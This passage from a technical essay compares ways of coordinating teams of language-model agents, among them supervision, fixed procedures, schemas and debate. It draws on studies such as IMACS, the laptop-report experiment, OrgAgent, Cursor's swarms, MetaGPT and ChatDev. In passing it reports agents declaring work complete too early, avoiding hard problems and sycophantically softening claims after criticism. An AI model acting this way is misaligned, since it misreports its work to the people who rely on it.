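| Shared values | 13 | 3 | 5 | Agents with the same values rate the same crack differently |
| Open discussion | 19 | 4 | 35 | Agents compromise on a wrong rating |

Under **direct supervision**, the orchestrator makes one call to divide the work and sends five orders. Two workers review three documents each, the other three review two each, and all five send back a message. The orchestrator then writes the report. Sending one review back first adds two calls and two messages. The weak point is the orchestrator's reading of the workers' summaries. If a worker mentions in passing that one bridge carries the diversion route for another, the orchestrator has to notice this and pass it on, and Anthropic reports that such details often disappear after several handoffs. But the orchestrator does at least check the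 workers' output. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination.

Under a **fixed workflow**, each agent reviews two documents using the same checklist, and the sixth agent then collects the others' reviews and writes the report. This works until a document contains something the checklist's author didn't anticipate, such as the news that the bridge closed last month.

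The designer could instead build an assembly line like the one in the pottery, with five agents each performing one step on every document. That would take 61 calls and 60 messages, because each of the twelve documents would go through five steps and five handoffs. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises against dividing work by type this way. In one of the company's experiments, agents specialized as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

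An **output schema** might require every review to give the worst defect, the page that describes it and an urgency rating, with each rating defined. The agents can read the documents however they like. Software can check that the page exists, but it can't easily tell whether the defect deserves an urgency rating of 5. A verifier could judge that, but checking the reviews one by one would take twelve more calls.

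With **specialized instructions**, each agent has a package for one type of bridge, such as steel or stone, and software assigns each document to an agent by the bridge type on its cover. A bridge with a steel deck on crumbling stone piers belongs to both types, so it will cause the same trouble as a patient whose illness crosses two hospital departments.

**Shared values** are the weakest of these arrangements for this job. All six agents may be told to put public safety before cost, but that doesn't determine whether a given crack should be rated 2 or 4. Values are more useful for decisions that nobody could have specified in advance, such as whether to mention a danger outside the report's scope.

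In an **open discussion**, each agent reviews two documents and sends its reviews to the other five agents, for a total of 30 messages. Each agent then uses one call to revise its reviews, and five agents send the results to the sixth, which writes the report. Every extra round of discussion adds six calls and 30 messages. A shared workspace would replace the 30 messages with six posts, but each agent would still have to read the other five posts, so the models would process about as much text.

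Only discussion lets the agent responsible for one bridge directly ask about another, but agents can also talk each other out of the right answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams free to organize themselves performed worse than their best member, by up to 41.1 percent on machine learning tasks, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to average expert and non-expert views. If one agent has seen the crack and rates it 5 while the others say 3, the team may report a 4 to the city.

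The four arrangements based on standardization have identical counts because most of the effort they require comes before the work starts. Somebody has to write the checklist, define the ratings or prepare the packages on steel and stone. For a single report, letting the agents talk may take less effort. A city that inspects its bridges every year can reuse the schema, so it has more reason to standardize. Mintzberg gave the same explanation for why large and old organizations rely on rules.

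The table also shows that a single agent needs as few calls as any team and no messages. However, it takes longer, and it ends with all twelve documents in its context window unless it discards each one after reviewing it. Anthropic reports that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, partly because several agents must each read the same background.

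We can't tell from call counts which arrangement produces the best report. Liu ran a small comparison on software repair, legal review and two kinds of document work. With commercial models such as GPT-4.1 mini, a single agent averaged 92 for quality over twelve runs, a fixed pipeline 89 and a shared workspace 94. With weaker open models, over eight runs each, the single agent averaged 69, the pipeline 76 and the workspace 73. The extra steps may have helped the weaker models more, but there were too few runs to be sure. Liu also reports that shared-state and adaptive teams were several times as efficient as imitations of human organizations, but that result comes from a simulation in which no language model did any of the tasks.

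### Mintzberg as a setting

Chen and colleagues' system, IMACS, implements some of this mapping in software. They argue that most frameworks for agent teams fail to separate three decisions: who is on the team, how the members align their work, and which algorithm combines their contributions. A developer who wants to replace voting with debate may then also have to rewrite the team. IMACS separates the decisions, so a developer can change one without changing the others.

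It defines an organization as

*O* = (*R*, *μ*, *κ*, *ρ*)

- *R* is the set of roles, which come from the nine team roles described by the British management researcher Meredith Belbin, such as the chair.
- *μ* assigns a language model to each role.
- *κ* is one of Mintzberg's original five coordinating mechanisms.
- *ρ* labels each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed, a scheme that managers call RACI. At most one role can be accountable.

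For the bridges, a designer might set *κ* to direct supervision and create a chair that runs on the model GLM-5.2 and is accountable, a critic that runs on DeepSeek and is consulted, and several reviewers that are responsible.

The fusion algorithm, which the researchers call a collaboration protocol, is a separate function:

*π* : (Task, Team, Blackboard) → Result

IMACS includes six published protocols. Voting takes the agents' most common answer. In debate, agents criticize each other's answers and revise their own. In Reflexion, they revise in response to written feedback on their own attempts. Plan-and-Execute divides the task into parts before doing it. Mixture-of-Agents has one agent combine several proposals, while LLM-Blender ranks the proposals before fusing them. Any protocol will run with any organization, because the protocol uses only a pool of agents and a shared blackboard,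 but some combinations may not work well.

Separating the coordinating mechanism, *κ*, from the protocol is useful to a programmer but fits Mintzberg poorly. In IMACS, the protocol largely determines how the agents coordinate. Debate looks like mutual adjustment and Plan-and-Execute involves something like supervision, whatever the value of *κ*. If a designer sets *κ* to direct supervision and then chooses voting as the protocol, no agent in the team will supervise any other.

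### Testing organizations in IMACS

The researchers tried three ready-made organizations with two protocols on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The default organization uses Belbin's roles, another takes its name, Adhocracy, from Mintzberg, and the third imitates the three departments of China's Tang dynasty government. Each cell of the grid shows the share of ten problems that the team solved.

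| Protocol | Belbin | Adhocracy | Three departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Debate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the organization makes a real difference, since the score under a given protocol varies by up to 0.20 between organizations. But 0.20 is two problems out of ten, and their next experiment suggests that chance alone could produce a gap that large.

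That experiment compared three versions of the Belbin team that differed only in who was labeled accountable: the chair, the critic or nobody. The code for voting and debate never reads that label, so the three versions were functionally the same team. Their scores still differed by 0.17 on average in single runs, but when averaged over three repeats they were within 0.04 of each other. The grid results predate these repeats, and the differences between them are hardly larger than the noise. The three organizations also differ in several ways at once, so even if their scores differed reliably, we could not tell which feature was responsible.

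The choice of accountable agent mattered for LLM-Blender, where that agent writes the final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the average score was 0.34 with the chair accountable and 0.42 with the critic accountable. The score was higher with the critic in all three repeats. Three repeats would agree on a direction by chance one time in four, but the score was also higher with the critic in another set of runs, at 0.48 against 0.34. With Mixture-of-Agents, where the chair combines the proposals no matter which agent is accountable, the ranking of the three versions changed from one repeat to the next.

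In the LLM-Blender result, moving the accountability label from the chair to the critic also gave the final writing to DeepSeek instead of GLM-5.2, so the result doesn't show that an accountable agent takes more care, as an employee might. Chen and colleagues say that accountability worked by changing which model did the work. They then guessed that whichever model was better on its own should write the answer, but this held for only one of three datasets in two of the repeats. The best choice changed again when they assigned different models to the roles. A designer who wanted a general rule, as Mintzberg did, would at least need to add the choice of model to the contingency factors.

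Chen and colleagues also compared the team protocols with the strongest single model on each of five benchmarks and concluded that none exceeded it. The nearest to an exception was Plan-and-Execute on HotpotQA, which scored 0.54 against 0.53, but that difference is too small to mean anything with ten questions. On three of the benchmarks the single model had a perfect score, so no team could have done better. The strongest model also varied between benchmarks, so a designer who wants to use a single model has to know in advance which one will be best. Still, the results give no reason to build a team for tasks as short as these.

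IMACS can also learn which protocol to use for each kind of task by trying them and tracking quality and cost. In a simulation, this earned an average reward of 0.708, compared with 0.669 for the best single protocol. The simulated scores came from trends in earlier papers, so the result shows that the learning method works but not that the protocols would perform as simulated. The method chose only among protocols and did not change the organization, including *κ*.

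### Does any of this test the mechanisms?

Chen and colleagues' main paper reports no experiment that varies only *κ*, so we can't tell from their results whether direct supervision is better than mutual adjustment for any task, or whether *κ* has any effect. They leave the joint choice of protocol and coordinating mechanism to future work.

IMACS gives the coordination mechanism, *κ*, to the agents as text in their context, and the protocol runs the same code whichever mechanism the designer chose. Any effect of *κ* must therefore come from the wording. For example, an agent can read that the team coordinates by supervision without ever receiving an order.

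Text alone can sometimes change how a team works. The organized teams of embodied agents also got their structure through prompts, and the researchers found that naming a leader affected the team's efficiency. But an experiment on *κ* would measure how models respond to a description of a mechanism, not how well the mechanism coordinates work. If telling six agents about supervision doesn't improve their report on the bridges, that isn't evidence against supervision.

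A better test would build each mechanism into the software and keep everything else the same. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) come closer to this in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They define coordination to include which agents can message which, who decides, and how the team combines its answers. They gave five arrangements the same model, tools and prompt template, and had them forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Three of their five predictions about the kinds of error each arrangement would make were correct. However, no difference between two arrangements was statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. They used ten times as many questions as Chen and colleagues had problems in each cell, so a convincing comparison of Mintzberg's mechanisms will probably need hundreds of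 tasks. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) isolates authority even more carefully, by comparing flat and hierarchical teams that have the same roles and communication links.

### Keeping the organization outside the models

*LAMAS* (Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the organization in software than IMACS does. It builds on the same older research on agent organizations that produced MOISE+. The design separates each position from whoever fills it. A position agent holds the rights and duties of a post and monitors whether the team respects them, while a member agent does the work. The member can be a language-model agent, a conventional program or a person, and the organization can replace it without changing the position, much as a company can hire a new accountant without redesigning the job.

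For the bridges, one position might have a duty to get every rating of 5 confirmed by a second reviewer. In IMACS, a designer could write that duty as text, but the model might not act on it. In LAMAS, the position agent would monitor whether the duty was met, whichever model was doing the reviewing.

LAMAS can also change its organization while the team is working. It monitors performance, and when a rule indicates a need for change, the agents can negotiate a new arrangement. A simulation of the organization first estimates the effect of the change. The researchers also want to use the system's logs to reconstruct how the agents actually work together, and compare that with the official design. Mintzberg made a related point in *Structure in Fives*, his shorter book of 1983, where he wrote that formal structures develop like roads in a forest, along paths people have already worn. Dellen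 and colleagues present an architecture but don't compare teams, and they consider it an open question how to apply their preferred learning method to language-model agents.

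## Does a supervising agent improve the team's work?

A supervising agent seems to help most by dividing a job that is too big for one agent. There is less evidence that it helps by sending work back for revision. In the most careful experiment so far, teams whose supervisor could order revisions wrote slightly worse reports at a higher cost. Most other experiments can't separate these effects because they change several of the supervisor's powers at once.

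Suppose six agents are again reviewing inspection reports on twelve bridges. A supervisor could do any of the following:

- divide the job, for example into one review per bridge
- assign each part to a particular agent
- review the results
- order an agent to revise its work
- combine the reviews and settle disagreements between them

A designer can give an agent any of these powers without the others. For instance, ordinary software could assign the bridges, and an agent could be allowed to comment on the reviews but not to reject them.

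Early experiments simply named a leader. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, three agents did chores in a simulated home. With a leader, a GPT-3.5 team finished 9.76 percent faster and a GPT-4 team 5.28 percent faster, but the GPT-3.5 gain was significant only on a one-sided test and the GPT-4 gain was not significant. GPT-4 teams were faster when they elected their own leader or when a person led them. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

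Three newer experiments compare flat and hierarchical teams, with conflicting results. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* and *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) favor flat teams. The evidence in *OrgAgent* mostly favors hierarchy.

| | *Loop-Back Authority* | *OrgAgent* | Muralidharan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Business reports on laptops | Questions about texts | Questions about common sense and social situations |
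| Models | Five large models, including GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 8B | Four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) |
| Flat team | Works in a fixed sequence | Discusses as equals | Debates, then votes |
| Hierarchical team | Same sequence, but a manager can order revisions | Managers plan, workers answer, another agent writes the final answer | A leader gives instructions and decides |
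| Better team | Flat, by a little | Hierarchical in 7 of 9 comparisons | Flat in 15 of 16 comparisons |

### A manager with and without authority

Burak Agachan and two colleagues at Leiden University came closest to isolating the effect of authority. Their teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using each laptop's specifications and at least five Amazon customer reviews. The Researcher gathered the material, the Analyst looked for patterns, the Writer drafted the report, the Critic checked it, and the Manager passed the work from one to the next. One flat team and one hierarchical team reported on each laptop, producing 86 reports.

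In the flat teams, the Manager could comment on work but, under its prompt, had no authority to reject it. In the hierarchical teams, it could order the others to redo their work, up to twice per report. The other agents had the same prompts, tools and data in both kinds of team. The researchers assigned models to roles at random and kept those assignments for both reports on the same laptop. The comparison is imperfect because the hierarchical Manager also read all the team's work so far, while the flat Manager read only the latest piece.

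Five language models then scored every report from 1 to 5. The utility score averages ratings of how practical the recommendations were, how well the report traced faults to their causes, and how much strategic depth it had. The writing clarity score averages ratings of structure, coherence and conciseness.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
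| Writing clarity (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat teams scored about 0.09 points higher on both measures. The researchers express this as *d*, the average difference between the two reports on a laptop divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

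*d* = mean(flat − hierarchical) / SD(flat − hierarchical)

This gives a *d* of 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for clarity. A *d* of 0.42 usually counts as a small to medium effect, but it measures the gap relative to how much the gap varies between laptops, and a reader might not notice the gap itself. Each utility score averages fifteen ratings, from five judges on three questions. Lowering one or two of those ratings by a single point would change the score by about as much as the 0.094 gap.

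The utility result held when the researchers dropped any one of the five judges. The clarity result was less robust, and GPT-5.4's judgments slightly favored the hierarchical teams' writing. Two people also compared the reports on 20 laptops without knowing which team had written which. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 cases, and the other in 7 of 19, excluding one tie.

The hierarchical teams used 51.5 percent more tokens and took about a third longer, but their work was not reliably better on any measure of quality.

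### Did the revisions do the damage?

Agachan and colleagues attribute the extra hedging to the revisions, not to having a manager with authority. The Manager ordered at least one revision in 32 of the 43 hierarchical runs. Before any revision, the Writer's drafts hedged about as much as the flat teams' reports, with 3.57 hedging words per 1,000 compared with 3.30. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised its draft, hedging rose from 3.50 to 5.45. The Writer hardly ever reconsidered the report. The median revision kept 88 percent of the earlier text, and revised drafts tended to soften claims and add qualifications. The researchers think this is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with criticism whether or not it is right.

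The drafts are good evidence that revision caused the hedging, because the laptop, the models and the roles stayed the same while the text changed. The evidence that revision lowered the scores is weaker, because the judges scored only the finished reports. Clarity scores were 0.14 points lower for each extra revision the Manager ordered, but the Manager presumably sent back weaker work more often. The difference halves without three runs in which the Manager asked for more revisions than the limit allowed. In the 11 runs without revision, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones (4.76 against 4.67 for utility), but 11 pairs are too few to show a real difference.

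It is also unclear whether the extra hedging was a fault. The 53 percent increase comes to about two more hedging words in a thousand-word report, and "may" could well be the right word when the evidence about a laptop is a handful of customer reviews. The judges were told to give top marks for strategic depth to reports that explicitly connected a laptop's flaws to business effects such as return rates. Customer reviews can hardly establish such effects, so the scoring may have favored confidence over accuracy.

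### Does authority help when the work can be checked?

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can offer only an opinion. This is plausible, but their experiment never shows authority improving anything. The only content they could check exactly was the specifications, such as memory, processor and price. Managers had almost nothing to correct there, because every specification was correct in 85 of the 86 reports, and the one error was in a hierarchical team's report.

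Testing the claim would require a task in which first drafts often contain errors that a program can detect, such as writing code that must pass tests. One group of teams would revise only after a failed test, and another would revise whenever the manager was dissatisfied. The researchers propose a comparison of this kind but have not run it.

Their evidence that authority can help comes from *OrgAgent*, where the questions have short, definite answers. But only the researchers had the answer key. The reviewing agent had to judge a draft by rereading it, much like the Manager in the laptop teams, and the agent responsible for compliance checked only the format. A definite answer makes a question easy for researchers to grade, but not necessarily easy for a supervisor to check.

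### A company of agents

The hierarchical teams in *OrgAgent* are organized like a company. Three agents with executive titles plan the work and decide which workers to use. Another agent then drafts an answer, usually with a reviewer and sometimes with a specialist. A separate agent writes the final answer. In the flat version, seven agents with these same roles discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

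The researchers used three sets of questions. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and MuSR questions are about long stories such as murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage, and some cannot be answered from it. MuSR scores are the percentage of correct answers, while scores on the other two measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

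| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
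| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

Most of these gaps are far larger than those between the laptop reports. Much of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 seems to come from abstaining on questions that have no answer. The single agents never abstained on these questions and the flat teams did so at most 3 percent of the time, but the hierarchical teams abstained 19 to 37 percent of the time. If half the questions had no answer, abstaining on 37 percent of them would add about 18 points with GPT-OSS-120B, more than half of the 32-point lead over the flat team. A single agent with a clear rule about when to leave a question blank might do as well on those questions, and it would cost much less to run than a company of agents.

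The hierarchical teams in *OrgAgent* also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat ones, whereas those in the laptop experiment used 50 percent more. The results differ because "flat" means different things in the two experiments. The flat laptop teams passed their work down a line once, which in Mintzberg's terms is mostly a standardized work process. The flat teams in *OrgAgent* coordinated by mutual adjustment, with seven agents reading one another's contributions. Adding a manager to a simple procedure increases token use, while replacing a long discussion with a few managers reduces it. Both kinds of team used more tokens than a single agent. On SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-5 mini, a single agent used 458 tokens per question, the hierarchical team 3,245 and the flat team 15,683.

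These results are a reason to prefer the whole company-like arrangement to an open discussion, at least for questions like those in MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0. They can't show which of the supervisors' powers caused the difference, because the two kinds of team differed in planning, choice of workers, review, number of rounds and control of the final answer.

### A leader or a vote?

Muralidharan and colleagues also compared supervision with discussion, but their flat teams did better than their hierarchical ones. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered a question independently, read one another's answers, revised their own and took a majority vote. In the hierarchical teams, a leader told each subordinate how to approach the question, read the answers and made the final decision, even against the majority. The larger hierarchical teams also had two middle managers.

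With a small Llama model, for example, the flat teams got 79 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions right and the hierarchical teams got 69 percent. The only exception among sixteen combinations of model and task was a Mistral model classifying posts for hate speech, where the hierarchical teams scored 41 percent and the flat teams 36 percent. The size of the overall gap is uncertain. It averages about 8 points in the main table of results but 5.26 points in the statistical test, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks.

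The vote may explain much of the gap. If five agents each have an independent 65 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the chance that a majority is right is

Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5, *k*) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.76

A leader who ignored the others would be right only 65 percent of the time. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting, and a sensible leader would usually follow the majority anyway. Still, the experiment compares two ways of deciding as much as it compares supervised and unsupervised work. Testing a hierarchical team whose leader gave instructions but let everyone vote would help separate the two effects.

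The leader's instructions may also have done harm. The leader could tell an agent to concentrate on edge cases or look for counterexamples, which is risky when the question is about common sense. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may favor flat teams, because such questions have no obvious parts to divide among specialists. This leaves little for a supervisor to do if its main purpose is to coordinate divided work.

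### Supervisors in use

Companies have mostly used supervising agents on jobs that need dividing. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent plans a search and creates subagents to carry out parts of it in parallel. In the passage that Willison quotes, the company reports that this team outperformed a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on an internal test. The percentage is relative, so a rise from 40 points to 76 would be a 90 percent gain.

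Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. The team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so some of its advantage may come from the extra searching those tokens allowed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* recommends teams for valuable jobs that split into many parallel parts or involve more information than fits in one context window. It describes most coding as less suitable, because fewer parts can proceed independently and agents were not yet good at delegating to each other in real time.

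By January 2026, the coding company Cursor was running hundreds of agents on a single program, a setup Fortune (2026) compared to a software team. Cursor had started with a flat team in which, as Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, all the agents had equal status and used a shared file to claim tasks and see what the others were doing. Agents had to lock the file before changing it and spent most of their time waiting, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor tried removing the locks, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

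Cursor then tried several kinds of supervisor, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one version, a single agent planned the project, created tasks, checked on the workers, reviewed and merged their code, and decided when the project was finished. This agent sometimes stopped for no apparent reason, did the work itself or declared the job complete too early. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once. In another version, a separate agent merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

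In the version Cursor kept, planners divide the job but don't code. They don't assign tasks to particular workers, because any free worker can take the next one. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each works on its own copy of the program, then sends a report to the planner that created the task. If part of the project is too big for one planner, that planner creates a subplanner, much as a company adds a level of managers to narrow the span of control. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typo could hold up the whole team. It accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommended a final clean-up before release.

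This experience suggests that a supervisor's powers work better when separated, and that the most valuable of them is dividing the job. But this is an engineer's account of building one system, not a controlled experiment. Cursor changed the models and the instructions along the way, and Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them. The shared file may also have contributed to the flat team's failure. Lin adds that Cursor had tried to copy ideas from organizational design and found that not all of them work for agents.

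A newer test shows that supervisors alone are not enough. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how teams rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or its tests. The teams ran on either an old or an improved version of Cursor's system, with the same models. After four hours, the improved teams passed 73 to 85 percent of a set of hidden tests, and the old ones passed 11 to 77 percent. All the improved teams later reached 100 percent.

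Both versions had planners and workers, so the improvement must have come from something else. In the old version, planners sometimes built the same component twice without knowing it, or kept undoing each other's changes. In one run, the old team made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new team's pace, but those changes caused more than 70,000 conflicts. The new team had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Its planners recorded their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts between workers. As in Mintzberg's organizations, direct supervision worked better alongside other coordinating mechanisms.

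The new system also had several reviewers. One saw everything a worker had done, another only the result, and another only the program's code. Lin suspects that these reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the work, which seems to conflict with the laptop experiment. The two findings could be compatible, since code offers more ways to detect a mistake than a business report does, such as checking whether it compiles. But Cursor introduced the reviews together with many other changes, so their separate effect is unknown.

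Dividing the job between planners and workers can also save money, because the workers can run on a cheaper model. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that rebuilding SQLite cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, and $5,153 with Opus 4.8 in both roles, though Cursor graded the second run only informally. Even the cheapest run used 2.6 billion tokens. The planner produced a small share of them but accounted for about two thirds of the bill.

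Replacing Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5, a more powerful planner, did not reduce the total cost. Planning cost slightly less, but the same workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole job cost $2,234. Lin did not report a run in which one agent did the entire job, so we can't tell how much of the work needed a team.

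## When do written procedures or open discussion coordinate agents well?

Written procedures seem to coordinate agents well when the designer knows the steps in advance and there is a reliable check on the results. Open discussion has a weaker record. When several agents have the same information, debate usually works no better than asking one agent the question several times and taking the most common answer. Discussion has worked better among agents that run on different models, perhaps especially on problems where a correct argument is easy to recognize.

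### A software company in writing

In 2023, two research groups each built a team of language-model agents that imitates a software company. Both teams turn a short request, such as one for a simple game, into a program, but they differ in what agents in different roles send each other.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) writes a company's standard operating procedures into the agents' prompts. Agents in five roles work in a fixed order, and each passes on a particular kind of document.

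| Role | Works from | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | A requirements document |
| Architect | The requirements document | A list of files, data structures and interfaces, and a diagram of how the parts interact |
| Project Manager | The system design | A list of tasks |
| Engineer | The tasks and the design | Code |
| QA Engineer | The code | Tests |

The order of the steps standardizes the work process, and the format of each document standardizes the output. Agents put their documents in a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the documents its role needs and starts work only when all of them have arrived.

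Most earlier teams of agents had exchanged unstructured messages. Hong and colleagues thought that details would get distorted as they passed from agent to agent. They also worried that agents would make small talk, such as the architect asking the product manager about lunch. A requirements document leaves less room for distortion and small talk.

Documents did not stop agents in the first version of MetaGPT from overlooking errors when they reviewed code. In a later version, the Engineer agent wrote and ran tests, and fixed the code up to three times if it failed them. This raised scores on two sets of programming problems by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points.

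*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the conversation but puts it inside a fixed sequence of design, coding and testing. Two agents handle each task within a phase. One gives instructions, the other proposes solutions, and they talk until they agree. The agent proposing solutions can ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase, so later agents needn't read the whole conversation. ChatDev standardizes the order of the work, as MetaGPT does, but mixes direct supervision and mutual adjustment within each step.

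Each group reported that its own system was better. Hong and colleagues rated how well the programs ran on seven tasks, and gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Qian and colleagues found that 88 percent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 percent of MetaGPT's, and human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88 percent of comparisons. The two groups used different tasks and measures, so these results don't show whether documents or conversations work better.

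### How do agent teams fail?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later ran both systems on the same tasks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 traces, which are records of complete runs, from seven systems. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 percent.

To find out why, six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of failures and ended with 14 kinds. Three annotators then labeled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

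κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's model o1 then labeled the full collection. It matched the experts' labels 94 percent of the time, but its kappa was 0.77. Most failures are absent from most traces, so labelers would agree about 74 percent of the time by chance.

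| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds | Mechanism that may have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements | Standardized processes and outputs |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification | Mutual adjustment |
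| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early | Output standards or supervision |

The last column is an interpretation, because Cemri and colleagues don't use Mintzberg's mechanisms. They do draw on organization theory, and argue that even an organization of capable individuals can fail badly if its structure is flawed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests a similar reading, matching the categories to the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for finished work.

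Some failures fit Mintzberg's mechanisms well. In one trace, an agent managing a phone app had documentation saying the username was a phone number. The supervisor tried to log in with an email address, and the phone agent replied only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor never asked why, and the task failed. This is a clear breakdown of mutual adjustment, but withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3 percent of failures. The most common kind of misalignment, at 13.2 percent, is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen even when an agent works alone.

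The shares of failures also don't show that standardization works worse than discussion. These systems rely heavily on written roles and procedures, so there are many rules to break, and the study doesn't count how often each mechanism succeeded. The shares also depend on how a team is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations arise only if the agents share a process. These made up 20.7 percent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found. Most of the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so current teams may fail in different proportions.

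The comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev is more informative because Cemri and colleagues gave both systems the same 100 programming tasks and the same model. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer failures of system design and misalignment than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. They attribute the first difference to MetaGPT's detailed procedures and the second to ChatDev's separate review and testing phases.

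With the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the annotator recorded 94 cases of agents not knowing when to stop in ChatDev's 100 runs, and 3 in MetaGPT's. A step in MetaGPT ends when the document is ready, whereas two ChatDev agents in conversation have to notice that they have finished. With the weaker CodeLlama-7b, the counts were 97 for ChatDev and 76 for MetaGPT, so a procedure is of limited use if the model can't follow it.

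Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which originally solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25 percent). With clearer role instructions that let only a superior end a conversation, it solved 11 (34.4 percent). In another version, the agents repeated the work until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers were satisfied, and the system solved 13 (40.6 percent). These gains are small enough that chance may explain part of them. They suggest that ordering agents to revise can help when the work is a program, though such orders did little for the laptop reports.

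Checks have to cover the right things. ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program because it compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. A fixed sequence can also produce a confident answer from weak evidence. In one forecast that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov examined, later agents in a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found anything substantial.

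Standard formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse system running on a fairly small model. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures happened because the model didn't produce the required format, so the team never gave a usable answer. *Maat* (2026) uses ordinary software to compare each handoff with a written contract. This can detect a missing field or a name that changes between documents, but not every kind of failure in Cemri's list. *Think-on-Process* (2024) makes procedures less rigid by generating a new development process for each job, which ChatDev then follows.

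### Does debate beat asking again?

Experiments on mutual adjustment among agents most often use multi-agent debate, as Muralidharan and colleagues' flat teams did. Each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the agents then usually vote. The obvious alternative is self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times without discussion and the most common answer is used.

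Debate is expensive because every agent reads every other agent's answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers one could buy with the same number of tokens:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

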